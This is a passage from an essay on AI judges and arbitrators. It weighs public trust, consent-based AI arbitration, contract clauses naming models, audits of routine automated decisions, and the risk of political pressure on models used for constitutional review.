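Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues also found, in *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (2023), that participants trusted a human judge more than an algorithmic one, even though they recognised that the algorithm would be cheaper and faster. Trust in the algorithm was especially low in emotionally complicated cases.

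Both studies asked about imaginary disputes before most people had much experience with capable chatbots. Volokh expects attitudes to soften with familiarity, and compares AI judges with in vitro fertilisation. In American polling, approval of in vitro fertilisation rose from 26% in 1969 to 60% in 1978, while disapproval fell from 62% to 28%. But people never come to accept some inventions, so one example can't show whether they will accept AI judges.

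Perceived fairness is a poor substitute for actual fairness. If clearer explanations make people trust an AI judge more, a developer can increase trust with clear explanations that have little to do with how the system decides. A court that relied on satisfaction surveys to evaluate the system could end up with one that litigants liked but that was biased.

### When the parties agree

Consent removes much of the objection that an AI system lacks the authority to decide. Two construction firms that choose the AAA's AI arbitrator have authorised it to decide their dispute, and they may sensibly prefer a quick answer to a perfect one. An award generally binds only the parties and sets no precedent, so a misreading of their contract doesn't become law for anyone else.

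An AI arbitrator could still repeat the same bias across many cases. The AAA trained its system on past awards, which may have favoured contractors over owners, or the reverse. Koenecke and colleagues warn that a tool trained on biased rulings can lead to more biased rulings, which may then become training data. Because arbitration is usually private, outsiders would find this bias hard to notice. Volokh suggests that a consumer group and a business group could agree on test cases and acceptable results before endorsing an AI arbitrator. If they couldn't agree on the results, they would at least learn which questions they disagreed about.

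The parties can also choose the model in advance. Arbel and Hoffman would let them name one in the contract, and Rizner proposes a "model of record". This is attractive because two firms signing a contract usually don't know which of them will later want to get out of it, so neither has much reason to pick a biased model.

That reasoning fails when one side writes the contract. A company with 50,000 tenants knows it will be the landlord in every dispute. It can test ten models on typical disputes and write the most favourable one into its leases, and few tenants will have the time or knowledge to object. The AAA's system avoids this problem for now because it handles only two-party construction cases and both sides opt in, but the association plans to extend it to other industries and types of case. Consumer and employment contracts would need a rule that lets the weaker party refuse the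 model after a dispute arises.

Even when the parties are equals, a contract clause that only names a model isn't enough, because a later version may favour the other side, as one did in the prenuptial dispute that Grimmelmann and colleagues describe. A useful clause would specify the version, the prompt and the number of runs. It would also provide for a fallback, most obviously a human arbitrator, in case the developer has withdrawn the model by the time a dispute arises.

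### Routine decisions that people did not choose

Someone who challenges a parking fine or a refusal of benefits hasn't agreed to an AI judge, so the system's legitimacy has to come from its accuracy and the chance to correct its mistakes. In most of these cases the law is settled, so the decision-maker's values have little room to affect the result and accuracy is easier to check.

The exceptions are hard to identify. An appeal filed a day late may look routine, even though the claimant was in hospital and the law allows an extension for good reason. Katz and Zamir's models mostly ignored fairness when told to follow the law. Such a model might treat the missed deadline as decisive unless its instructions mentioned the exception.

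The usual remedy for a wrong decision is an appeal to a human, but this helps only people who appeal. Suppose a system decides 100,000 cases a year and gets 2% wrong. If one in ten of the 2,000 people affected appeals, and human judges correct every error that reaches them, 1,800 wrong decisions still stand. The people who don't appeal may also have the least money, education or time. A court should therefore also check a random sample of decisions. A sample of 1,000 would include about 20 wrong decisions, enough to reveal a pattern if most of them hurt the same group.

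Whoever hears the appeal must also reach an independent view. Pruss and Allen mention research showing that people, including judges, use algorithmic advice in unexpected ways: some accept it too readily and others ignore it. A reviewer who starts from the system's polished draft may look for reasons to confirm it. She is more likely to catch a mistake if she reads the file and records a provisional decision before seeing the draft. This takes longer, but the court would need to do it only for appeals and the sample.

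With those safeguards, it is reasonable to use AI systems for routine decisions, as long as they perform at least as well as the officials who make those decisions now. The objection about authority is weaker here because a legislature can approve the system and the rules leave few values for the developer to supply. The danger of a repeated error is greater than in arbitration because one system may handle every claim in the country.

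### Constitutional review

When a court decides whether a law is constitutional, the legal text is often vague, the ruling applies to everyone, and the legislature usually can't reverse it with another law. Nobody affected has consented to the model, and there is often no higher court to correct it. All the objections are therefore close to their strongest here. Some of the work is still technical, though. Volokh notes that about half of the US Supreme Court's decisions are unanimous, and an AI system could help with many of those with little risk that its politics would matter.

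For the rest, Volokh proposes choosing AI judges openly for their ideology. Elected politicians or elected experts would test rival models and select the ones whose opinions persuaded them. The court would replace its models every three years to use better technology. To keep the court from following every change in public mood, the evaluators would serve staggered eighteen-year terms.

This answers the objection about authority better than any use of a commercial chatbot could, because it makes the model's values a political choice, but it gives up on separating those values from the model's rulings. It also creates a problem that human appointments mostly avoid. A president can only guess how a nominee will vote, but he could test a model on the cases he cared about and appoint it because of its answers. Volokh thinks this would let politicians satisfy their preferences more reliably, and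 adds that a model could refuse to discuss future cases if people thought such questions improper. But a court's job includes ruling against the politicians who chose it, so that reliability is a serious defect.

Governments can also influence a model's values without appointing it. Curl and colleagues note that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, refuses to answer questions critical of President Xi Jinping. In the United States, President Trump signed an order in July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models should not favour.

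A government is entitled to set standards for what it buys, and neutrality is a better standard than loyalty. The order covers only purchases by agencies, not by courts. But officials have to decide what counts as neutral, and a company that wants their business may train one model for all its customers. The same government is a party to many of the constitutional cases that a court would ask the model about.

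Presidents also influence human judges by appointing them, but a federal judge then has life tenure, and the president can't change her views when he dislikes a ruling. An AI developer can release a new version of a model every few months, and its government contracts come up for renewal, so politicians could press it to change how the model decides cases. To limit that pressure, a constitutional court that used AI would have to own its copy and keep the same version for years, even after much better models were available. Replacing the model every three years, as Volokh suggests, would give politicians a regular opportunity to influence it.
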